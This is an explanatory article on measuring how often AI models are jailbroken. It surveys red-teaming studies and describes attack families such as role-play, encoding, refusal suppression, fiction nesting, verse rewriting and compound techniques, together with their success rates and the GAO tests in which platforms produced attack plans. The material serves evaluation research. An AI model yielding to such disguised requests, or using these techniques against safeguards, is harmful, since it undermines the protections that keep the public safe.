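# Comparing how often reasoning models are breached by attacks unlike their safety training

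## What a breach rate measures and why unfamiliar attacks matter

A breach rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts at them, on which an AI model gives the help that its developer trained it to withhold. Research papers mostly call it the attack success rate, or ASR. Researchers and developers use it to compare models, but a model that breaches on 5% of requests is not necessarily safer than one that breaches on 40%, because both figures depend on what the testers asked for, how hard and how cleverly they attacked, and how each model behaved before any attack. The comparison is even harder when the attacks are unlike anything the developers prepared their models for. Those attacks matter especially because someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to stick to the methods its developer expected.

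### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection of writing. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and gives it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, typically by rewarding the replies that human raters or other AI models prefer.

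Suppose a developer decides that its chatbot must never explain how to make pancakes. (Pancakes stand in for the things developers actually restrict, such as help with weapons or crime.) The developer collects thousands of pancake questions, in the forms it expects users to type, and trains the model until it declines them. The model should still answer questions about waffles. If it declines those too, it is over-refusing, which real models also do. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake and one about Harry Potter's criminal history, both harmless but containing words that can trigger a safeguard. Any discussion of breach rates should include over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything has a breach rate of zero.

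Many current models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, and developers often hide it from users or show only a summary. Given a disguised pancake question, a reasoning model may use the trace to work out what the user is really asking for, and then refuse. It may also use the trace to decipher a request that a simpler model would not have understood, and then answer it. Reasoning could therefore raise or lower a breach rate, and only testing a given model can show which.

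### The parts of a test

The attacks come from red teaming, a term borrowed from security work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, describes red teaming in cybersecurity as emulating an adversary's attack to find weak points. It adds that for generative AI, the term has come to mean something closer to penetration testing, which tests a system's security. People commonly call an attack on a model's safety training a jailbreak.

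*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks a jailbreak test into parts, which the pancake question can illustrate. The base request is the plain question, "How do I make pancakes?" An attack technique changes the form of the input but keeps its purpose, for example by setting the question inside a story, translating it, encoding it, or leading up to it over several turns. Techniques that change the input in the same way make up an attack family, such as role-play or encoding. The altered request goes to the target, which is the model together with its settings, including the developer's standing instructions and the amount of randomness in the replies. A judge, either a person or another model, then checks the reply against the base request and decides whether it is a breach.

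Some replies are hard to classify. A refusal is not a breach and a working recipe for something harmful is, but a model that only partly understands an encoded question may answer a different one. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, labelled such replies "unclear". They counted any on-topic reply as a success for the attacker, whether or not its content was accurate. A judge who also required accuracy could report a lower breach rate from the same replies.

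If the tester sends 100 base requests once each using a single technique, and the judge marks 12 replies as breaches, the breach rate is 12% of requests at one attempt each. The same model would usually have a higher breach rate with ten attempts per request.

### Two ways that safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why a model that refuses a plain question would answer a disguised version of it. Researchers still sort attacks by these explanations.

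Wei and colleagues called the first type competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attack of this type creates a situation in which refusing would go against the rest of the model's training, for instance by giving innocent-looking instructions about the form of the answer that leave little room for a refusal. Wei and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming material. Telling the model to begin its reply with an eager opening led to breaches on 22% of the requests (7 of 32), compared with 6% (2) for a neutral greeting. Rules that excluded the usual language of refusal led to breaches on 25% (8), and reversing those rules led to none. These counts are small, but both comparisons suggest that the breaches depended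 on what the instructions said and not just on the presence of extra text.

The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can read and answer many kinds of input on which it was never trained to refuse. For example, a model can decode a pancake question written in an encoding that turns letters into unrelated characters, if enough of that encoding appeared in pretraining. But if the developer's thousands of refusal examples were all in plain English, the model has learned to refuse questions that resemble those examples, and it may or may not refuse the encoded one.

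Mismatched generalisation is the explanation that predicts breaches on unfamiliar inputs. It applies only when the model can understand an input that its safety training did not cover. An attack is out-of-distribution if its form was absent, or nearly absent, from the safety training, though outsiders can seldom inspect the training data to check. Wei and colleagues traced competing objectives to what developers train the model to optimise, so that conflict could persist even on a kind of attack that the model has encountered many times.

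Their results for encoded requests illustrate the first condition, understanding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller OpenAI model, was breached on 3% of them, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and was breached on 34%. The weaker model looked safer on this attack only because it did not understand the requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling models up would not solve the problem by itself, since each new ability adds kinds of input that safety training has to cover.

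Anthropic's Claude v1.3 illustrates the second condition. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. It even refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the format as much as the harmful content. But encoded requests still led to breaches 38% of the time, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks worked.

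Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and they described their confirmation of the explanation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons for particular failures as not well understood. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 are long out of date, but researchers are still testing the hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it with compound attacks. The reasoning is that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when they are combined, because the combination falls outside what safety training covered. The paper presents its results as empirical support for mismatched generalisation.

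Fewer defences also seem to handle mismatched generalisation. Zhang and colleagues list 19 earlier jailbreak detectors, tools that screen for attacks separately from the model's own refusals. They credit 18 with handling competing-objectives attacks but only 10 with handling mismatched generalisation. Their count is not neutral, because they were introducing a rival detector, but the gap is wide.

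### Showing a breach and measuring a rate

Red teaming began as a search for weaknesses. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can start working on it without knowing how often attacks succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues write that red teamers have since increasingly reported success rates, which red teamers and others use to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another.

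A tester who wants to prove that a breach is possible can pick any request, use any method, change approach partway through and stop at the first success. Measuring how often breaches happen requires setting the requests, the permitted methods and the amount of effort beforehand and keeping them the same for every model, because otherwise the breach rate would reflect the tester's choices as much as the model.

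Government tests show how much one kind of result can establish without the other. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes covert tests of the four most-used generative AI platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. After discussions with experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned each platform to one of them. In spring 2026, all four produced a plan that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. All four resisted at times by denying requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around the safeguards each time with what GAO calls common bypassing techniques. GAO then checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, as GAO notes on its summary page, but the platforms assembled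 it into viable plans within hours instead of the weeks or months this would otherwise have taken.

This is strong evidence that breaches are possible. The targets were the products the public uses, with all their layers of protection in place, and GAO put far more work into verifying the replies than most academic judges can.

Nobody can rank the four platforms from these results, though. Platforms A and B got the bombing scenario and C and D got the grid scenario, so any difference between A and C could come from the platform or the scenario. For example, A and B proposed an exact date and time, while D offered only a season. The bombing plans centred on scheduled public events, so D's vaguer timing may reflect its scenario rather than caution.

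Comparing A with B avoids that problem but has another. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. A single success could come from a platform that such a campaign breaches one time in five or from one that it breaches every time. GAO also replaced the platforms' names with letters, so a reader who found a meaningful difference could not tell which platforms it applied to.

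Judging by the four successes together, breaches were probably not rare in spring 2026 for a persistent tester with half a day to spare. If each platform had only a one-in-ten chance of being breached, independently of the others, all four would be breached about once in 10,000 repetitions of the exercise. The companies told GAO that they have since improved their models and safeguards. GAO describes its techniques only as common, so an outsider cannot tell whether the safeguards failed against unfamiliar attacks or against attacks the developers had trained against without fully fixing the problem.

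### Unequal attacks, requests and models

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because the comparison is between unlike things or the measurements have low validity. The 2023 figures from Wei and colleagues are old, but they show clearly how much the choice of attack can change the breach rate. The table gives the share of the same 32 requests on which each model was breached.

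| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base request only) | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Four techniques combined | 69% | 84% |
| A longer combination | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

A tester who used only the role-play prompt would rate Claude v1.3 far safer than GPT-4. A tester who used the four-technique combination would rate GPT-4 safer, and an attacker free to try everything would find the two equally vulnerable. These rankings differ because the attacks differ. Role-play was apparently a familiar attack for Claude v1.3, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how familiar it was to GPT-4, so the same prompt was not an equal test of both models. The same attack can also vary in strength between models, since one developed on a particular model may be much weaker against another.

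The choice of requests can also change how far apart two models appear. When Wei and colleagues moved from their 32 requests to a fresh set of 317, the breach rate for the four-technique combination rose from 69% to 86% on GPT-4 and from 84% to 89% on Claude v1.3, so the gap between the models shrank from 15 percentage points to 3. Chance may explain part of that change, since the first set was small, and Wei and colleagues considered the results on the two sets largely similar.

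Finally, models differ in other ways that affect a comparison of their breach rates. One may comply with many of the base requests without any attack, so some of the breaches counted under an attack were not caused by it. Another may not be capable enough to read an encoded question, or may reason at length while the model it is compared with answers immediately. A model's age also matters, because the attacks that worked on its predecessor are often public by the time it goes into training, and its developer can train against them. A low breach rate on those attacks is therefore expected, and it doesn't show how the model would do against an attack its developer has never seen.

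## Stating the claim and defining the rate before testing

Before running any attacks, a tester has to turn a claim like "Model B is safer than model A" into a specific, measurable quantity. This means defining who is attacking, what they want and how many times they may try, all of which the claim leaves open.

### From a claim to a quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures are facts about the patients in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so they use the figures to estimate survival rates in the whole patient population. Those true population rates are the estimands, the quantities being estimated. Whether the new treatment is "superior" is a further judgement that may also depend on side effects and cost.

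A breach rate of 12% describes the replies that the tester happened to collect. Anyone who uses it to call a model safer is relying on a true rate across all the requests and attacks the test represents, and is assuming that this true rate is a sensible indicator of safety.

To pin down the estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues use a threat model, an idea from computer security. It has three parts:

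- **Success criteria** determine which replies count as breaches. These are the ideal ruling, such as an expert would give after applying the developer's policy with care. The judge in the actual test only approximates it.
- **A distribution of requests** describes which harmful requests matter and how common each kind is. The tester's list is a sample from it.
- **Attack conditions** cover what the attacker knows, can use and can spend. They include whether the attacker may develop an attack on the target itself or must build it on another model and carry it over.

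Once the tester has also chosen a rule for combining repeated attempts, the rate to be estimated is fully defined. In the simplest case, it is the probability that a random request from the distribution leads to a breach under the stated conditions.

Chouldechova and colleagues then set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires the two estimands to be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another fails this condition, however many patients take part. Measurement validity requires the measured rates to reflect their estimands accurately, which they won't if some of the "harmful" requests are harmless or if the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on the other. A perfectly measured rate can still be irrelevant to safety, as it would be if a tester defined a breach as any reply containing the word "hibiscus".

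A comparison of two models can still be invalid when both take an identical test. If one developer's training data included the test's questions, they no longer measure the same thing in both models.

The tester also has to decide how far the claim extends beyond the requests tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, the US standards agency, February 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate has a larger margin of error because a different sample of questions would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. The same reasoning applies to breaches. One model may clearly be breached more often than another on 200 particular requests, but it may still be uncertain whether the same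 would hold for another 200 similar requests.

### What to count

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an "attack success rate", despite its name, is usually a share of requests rather than attacks, and that papers differ on how many attempts a request gets before it counts as a failure for the attacker. The table lists four units a tester could choose, with invented results.

| Unit | Example | Claim it can support |
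|---|---|---|
| Breaches per attempt | 4% of attempts | How often a single try works, on average |
| Requests breached within K attempts | 46% of requests within 20 attempts | How much a persistent attacker can get with that many tries |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 3 in a fixed search | Whether an attacker can find one method that works across a whole domain |
| Cost or time to first breach | 7 hours of expert work | How much effort an attacker needs |

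The number of breaches per attempt is a suitable measure for a developer who wants to know how often casual misuse will succeed. It understates the danger from an attacker who can retry many times, and the breach rate within K attempts is more relevant in that case.

A model can have a high breach rate within K attempts without having a universal jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A model could be breached on 90% of requests, each by a different technique, and have no universal jailbreak. An attacker would then have to search again for every new request. Papers blur this distinction by using "Top-1" sometimes to mean that at least one of many attempts worked on a request, and sometimes to mean the single best attack's success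 rate across all requests.

Models with similar breach rates can differ in how much time and money it takes to breach them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for both, and the finished attacks performed similarly. Finding the jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert time for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, so a breach rate measured with the finished attacks would have missed most of the improvement.

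### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Suppose that each attempt at a request has probability p of ending in a breach. The model then withstands one attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it withstands two with probability (1 − p)², and K with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one breach is whatever remains:

P(at least one breach in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

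If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and about 60% for 90. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the 90-attempt case to show that the success rate can rise steeply with more attempts even when each attempt is no more effective. They add that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks, where each attempt builds on the last and p changes. It also fails if the model's settings remove all randomness, because repeating the prompt then produces the same reply.

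Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula to a published comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported breach rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for a rival attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

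Their attack drew 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model passed the most promising one to the judge. The rival attack ran 500 search steps and then drew a single reply. The 0.89 therefore roughly estimates the chance that at least one reply in 392 is a breach, while the 0.31 estimates the chance that a single reply is. If the model refuses a request 99 times in 100 (p = 0.01), the chance of at least one breach in 392 replies is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%, so the request would almost always count as a success under the first rule and almost never under the second.

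The new attack may still be better, but these figures don't establish that. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of the 500 strings from the rival's search and counting a request as breached if any of them works.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on 50 requests to Vicuna, an older open model. An attack that sets the request inside layers of fiction breached the model on 32% of requests with one reply per request, while one that keeps rewriting the request did so on 64% with up to 25 replies. When both had at most five replies, the fiction attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point in the second test instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

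### Asking the plain question again

If repetition alone raises the rate, an attack that uses many attempts should have to beat the plain request repeated just as often. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on 160 requests and allowed most attacks that revise their prompts up to 50 revisions per request. The best attack reached a rate of 0.88 on Llama 2 7B, a smaller version of the model above. The no-attack baseline, which Chouldechova and colleagues cite as 0.31, came from making each request once.

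Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the same model 50 times each, with no attack. They set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a breach. Most of the 17 attacks had scored below 60%.

The 0.83 and the 0.88 are not directly comparable, because they come from different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two judges to agree on most replies, but the follow-up by Nguyen and colleagues suggests they may not. They asked Llama 2 7B a different set of 50 plain requests 100 times each, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. The breach rate was 100% according to a check for missing refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. One of the researchers read the replies and, using an informal standard,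 put the rate at about 42%. Some of the replies that the automated judges counted as breaches were incoherent, and each extra reply gives a lenient judge another chance to count an incoherent reply as a breach.

The 0.83 figure may well be too high. The effect itself is harder to dismiss, since all three automated judges had scored the same model at 0% when it answered each request once. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so we can't tell from these figures how current models respond to the same treatment. But the figures do show that a tester should include two baselines, one with the plain requests asked once and one with them asked as many times as the attack is tried. The attack's added effect is its rate minus the repeated baseline's rate.

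### Equal averages with different spreads

The formula applies to one request at a time, and p differs between requests. The rate for a whole test is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K across the requests, which can be very different from the formula's result for the average p.

Two models can both be breached on 10% of attempts but differ widely when each request is tried repeatedly. One might have a 10% chance of being breached on each attempt, whatever the request, while the other always answers the same tenth of requests and never answers the rest. A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish them. With ten attempts, the first model is breached on 65% of requests and the second on 10%. With 50 attempts, the first is breached on more than 99% and the second still on 10%. For a given average breach rate per attempt, the share of requests breached within K attempts is highest when all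 requests are equally vulnerable.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2 13B Chat. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of Huang and colleagues' settings, and also tried higher temperatures. The one-attempt breach rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the rate within 49 attempts rose as the replies became more random. Many requests had become less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others had moved from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-attempt average, but the 49-attempt rate rose because small chances add up over repeated attempts. On the 7B model, the one-attempt average also rose with temperature, so the difference between the two rates was less clear.

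Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that this spread can change which attack looks stronger on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. An attack that randomly changes letters and capitals had a lower one-attempt rate than an attack that uses a model trained to write additions to the request. By 15 attempts the random attack was ahead, and by 1,000 it had breached 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other. The curves of two target models could mathematically cross in the same way.

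A tester who can't run 1,000 attempts per request might estimate each p from 100 attempts and use the formula. The resulting estimate tends to be too low. A request with p = 0.002 has an 82% chance of no breach in 100 attempts, in which case the tester records its p as zero and predicts that it will never be breached. Yet it has an 86% chance of being breached within 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, Feng and colleagues found that this method missed the true rate at 1,000 attempts by 12 percentage points on average.

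Fitting a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the spread of p cut the error to 1.7 points. Under that model, the share of requests still unbreached shrinks by a factor of about (n/N)^α when the number of attempts grows from n to N. The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests have almost no chance of a breach. If 40% of requests remain unbreached after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 13% should remain unbreached after 1,000. The same fit can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen rate. The fit holds only for the requests, attack, model and judge that produced it, so a tester has to fit each model separately.

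### Combining versions of an attack

Most attacks also have their own settings, so the tester needs a rule for combining results across them. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran 36 versions of an encoding attack on three small open models, using 100 requests.

| Model | Best version | Average version | Any of 36 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
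| Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

The order of the models is the same in every column, but the gap between the last two is 35 percentage points for the best version, 4 for the average and 42 for any version. The best-version rate describes an attacker who already knows which version works best, the average describes one who picks a version at random, and the any-version rate describes one who tries them all. An attack in which a second model keeps rephrasing the request gave a similar spread on Mistral-7B, with 69% for the best version, 40% for the average and 88% for any.

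Maple and colleagues recommend reporting all of these figures. The average is the easiest to distort, because a tester can lower it by adding versions that never work, which leave the other two columns unchanged. The "any" column can only rise as the tester adds versions, so it means little unless the number of versions appears beside it.

### A template for the claim

A tester can settle all this on one page before sending the first request. In the example below, a bank is choosing between two fictional models, Finch and Heron, for a customer chatbot and worries that people will use it to plan fraud.

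| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Amateurs using ten techniques that neither developer has seen will get help with fraud on fewer requests from Heron than from Finch |
| Success criterion | The reply gives specific, usable help with the fraud in question; refusals, general warnings and answers to a different question do not count |
| Requests | 200, drawn at random from 2,000 that fraud investigators wrote |
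| Attack conditions | The same ten techniques for both models; text only; public default settings |
| Attempt budget | 20 per request: two with each technique, each in a new conversation |
| Unit | Share of requests with at least one breach in 20 attempts |
| Estimand | Finch's share minus Heron's, across all 2,000 requests |
| Result that would support the claim | A difference of at least 10 percentage points, with a margin of error that excludes zero |
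| Figures to report alongside | Breaches per attempt; the plain requests asked once and asked 20 times |
| Outside the claim | Skilled attackers, other techniques, larger budgets, other kinds of harm |

Suppose the test finds that 6% of attempts on Heron end in a breach, compared with 4% on Finch, but that within 20 attempts Heron is breached on 31% of requests and Finch on 46%. This happens because Heron's breaches are concentrated on a smaller group of requests that it answers often, while Finch occasionally answers many more. Without a written claim, the bank could call either model safer and cite a figure to support it. Because its claim uses the rate within 20 attempts, the result favours Heron, provided that the margin of error on the difference excludes zero. If the bank were mainly worried about customers who ask once and give up, it should have written a claim about single attempts,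 and the result would have favoured Finch.

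## Deciding which attacks count as out of distribution

The bank's claim about Finch and Heron covers "ten techniques that neither developer has seen", but the bank cannot check this directly because developers do not publish their safety training data. An outside tester has to infer whether an attack was in that data, separately for each model. If an attack was in Heron's data but not in Finch's, the test would compare a model trained on the attack with one that was not.

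### What an outsider can infer

The simplest test is to compare dates. If someone devised an attack after the developer finished training the model, the training data cannot have contained it. In practice both dates are uncertain. A developer's published cut-off date usually refers to pretraining, and safety training comes later. The attack may also be older than its publication, because people were already sharing it or the developer's own red team had found it. Even when the dates are correct, the result applies only to that model, since its successor's training data may include the attack.

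Keeping attacks private gives some assurance that they are out of distribution, because a developer can't train on a prompt it has never received. It can still train on a very similar prompt that its own staff wrote. Testing a commercial model through the developer's servers also sends the developer every attack, so the attacks are no longer private from that developer. Readers of the results also have to trust the tester's claim that the secret attacks were new.

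A model's behaviour can also suggest whether its developer trained it against an attack. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request in a role-play format, which Wei and colleagues took as a sign that Anthropic had trained it against that format. A tester can repeat this check with any attack by sending harmless questions both plainly and in the attack's form. If the model answers the plain questions and refuses the disguised ones, its developer has probably trained it against the disguise, although some models may refuse unusual inputs in general. If the model answers both, the tester learns little, because a developer who included harmless examples in the same form could have trained it to refuse only the harmful ones.

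An attack that someone wrote after the model's release, kept private and checked in this way is probably new to the model in some sense, but how new it is has to be assessed separately.

### Three degrees of novelty

An attack can differ from the training examples in its wording, in how it combines known techniques, or in its whole approach. The examples below assume a developer trained its model to refuse pancake questions in role-play stories and, separately, in one encoding.

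| Degree | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The text of the prompt | A role-play story with different characters |
| New combination | The pairing of known techniques | A role-play story written in the encoding |
| New family | The way the input changes | A question built up gradually over several turns |

A breach at each degree points to a different weakness. If new wording is enough to breach the model, it has learned to recognise little beyond particular prompts, and training on more varied examples of the same technique may fix this. If only new combinations of techniques work, the model has learned to resist the techniques one at a time. Adding examples is less practical here, because 20 techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A breach by a new family of attacks suggests that the model's refusals do not extend far beyond the kinds of attack in its training,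 and the developer may not know which kind to add next.

Testers should report a separate breach rate for each degree of difference from the safety training, because a combined rate depends on the mix of attacks. Suppose a model is breached by 2% of reworded attacks and 40% of attacks from new families. Its combined breach rate on "unseen attacks" would be 5.8% in a test with 90 reworded attacks and 10 from new families, but 36.2% if those numbers were reversed.

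New combinations are the easiest of the three to produce in quantity, and FAR.AI recombines known techniques for its leaderboard. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, from April 2026, also tests attacks of this type, against OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. It combines three techniques: a format that contrasts good and bad answers, an expert role, and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The attack success rate rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with all three.

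Those percentages are one and five out of seven categories of harm. A two-sided Fisher test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, gives a p-value of about 0.10. A paired test would be better because both conditions used the same seven categories, and it gives a p-value of at least 0.125. The study used ten prompts per category, but its breakdown by technique counts categories rather than prompts. A rise from 10 to 50 successes out of 70 prompts would have been much stronger evidence.

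The paper's case for mismatched generalisation also requires that the model resist each technique individually, but the paper reports a separate rate only for the contrast format. The expert role and the self-assessment together succeeded in three categories, so one of them may work fairly well alone. The contrast format and the self-assessment together succeeded in five categories, with or without the expert role. The paper suggests that the attacks work because several demands at once overload the model's safety reasoning. If that is right, a combination could keep working after the developer had trained against it, and its novelty would matter less than the load it creates.

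### Changing the style and keeping the content

Another approach is to rewrite harmful requests in a style or language that safety training probably neglected, without changing their meaning. Any rise in the breach rate should then come from the new style or language. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of requests rewritten as verse on 25 models from nine developers.

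The study used 1,200 harmful prompts from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each one into verse under fixed instructions not to add to or improve the harmful content. Each of the 25 models tested received every prompt once in prose and once in verse. Three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, also judged the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample. Across all the models, the breach rate was 8.08% in prose and 43.07% in verse.

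The prose baseline makes this study more informative than most, since it shows how much the form added for each model.

| Model | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one of the 25 models that did better against prompts in verse than in prose. The claim in the paper's abstract that verse raised attack success up to 18 times comes from Qwen3 Max. The abstract also gives a 62% success rate, which comes from 20 poems that the researchers wrote by hand. The 8% prose baseline comes from the other 1,200 prompts, so the two rates are not directly comparable because they measure different requests.

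Nobody outside the companies knows whether these models' safety training included verse. GPT-5 may have done well because its refusals carry over to unfamiliar styles or because OpenAI had trained it on disguised requests in literary form. The study can't show which explanation is right, and they lead to different predictions about how GPT-5 would handle another unfamiliar style. Verse breached GPT-5 nano only 1.5% of the time, but Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem.

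It is also hard to change only the style of a prompt. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined one open model, Qwen3-14B, whose breach rate was 10.4% in prose and 46.9% in verse. The verse prompts were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose ones. The researchers then took 30 pairs of prompts and added or removed one poetic device at a time. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into breaches, but rhyme was not the cause, because the researchers had replaced words that typically trigger a refusal to make the lines rhyme. Putting the explicit words back into poems changed the outcomes, as did taking them out of the prose.

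So part of the verse effect may come from vocabulary. If a model refuses when it sees certain words, any rewriting that avoids those words could breach it, and the attack would be closer to a new wording than to a new family of attack. Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute the breaches to a build-up of irregularities in style and word choice rather than to any single device. They also cite earlier work in which folktales did slightly better than poems, which suggests that verse belongs to a broader family of literary rewriting. To isolate style, a tester would need to add a prose version of the same length that avoids the same words.

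### Leaving a family out of the training

A developer knows its own training data, so it could say exactly which attacks were new to its model. OpenAI made a claim of this kind in December 2024. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its early reasoning models. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then collected reasoning and answers to safety-related prompts from a model given the relevant policy text, removed that text, and trained the new model on the prompts, reasoning and answers. This taught the new model to recall the policies and reason about them. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward replies that a scoring model with access to the policies rated highly.

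OpenAI reported "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios" and published an example in which its o1 model decodes an encoded request in its reasoning trace, recognises the trick and refuses. The announcement doesn't include figures for the generalisation claim or list the attack forms in the training data, so readers can't tell whether the encoding was new to o1. In a later post, OpenAI reported that rewarding beneficial traits improved a model's behaviour well outside the training examples and made it harder to steer with adversarial prompts.

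The verse study gives some later evidence about deliberative alignment because it tested gpt-oss-20b, which also had this training, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. The model's breach rate rose from 3.9% in prose to 23.3% in verse, a large increase, although 16 of the other 24 models had larger ones.

Outsiders can get the same knowledge as a developer by doing the safety training themselves. The strongest version of this design has four steps:

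1. Take an open model that has been through pretraining only, and collect training examples from several attack families.
2. Train one copy to refuse all of them. Train a second copy without one family, such as encoding, and add examples from the other families so that both copies receive the same amount of training.
3. Test both copies on encoded requests that neither has seen.
4. Repeat with each family left out in turn.

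If the first copy's breach rate on encoded requests is 5% and the second's is 45%, unfamiliarity accounts for about 40 percentage points. The attack is identical in both tests, so its strength cannot explain the gap. The comparison is still limited because pretraining data may include discussions of jailbreaks, someone has to decide where one attack family ends and the next begins, and a small open model may not behave like a commercial one. The result shows how much unfamiliarity matters under one kind of training, but it can't show which attacks are unfamiliar to Claude or Gemini.

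Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, used a similar design but left every attack family out of training at once. They trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 5,000 plain harmful requests with refusals and 30,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. They trained other copies on the same kinds of request, with written reasoning before each refusal. The table gives the breach rates with one reply per request.

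| Form of request | 8B, refusals only | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, refusals only | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (in training) | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role-play prompts shared online | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Cipher role-play | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Request put in the past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasive arguments | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

The models that learned only to refuse handled plain requests well but often failed on everything else. More training of the same kind did not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues increased the harmful examples from 800 to 5,000 and added more harmless ones, the 8B model's breach rate on plain requests fell from 7.5% to 3.5%, but its rate rose on three of the four unfamiliar attacks. Yet these models could often recognise the harm, which fits mismatched generalisation. When the researchers drew 128 replies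 per request and scored only the best one, breach rates on the unfamiliar attacks fell by an average of 60%.

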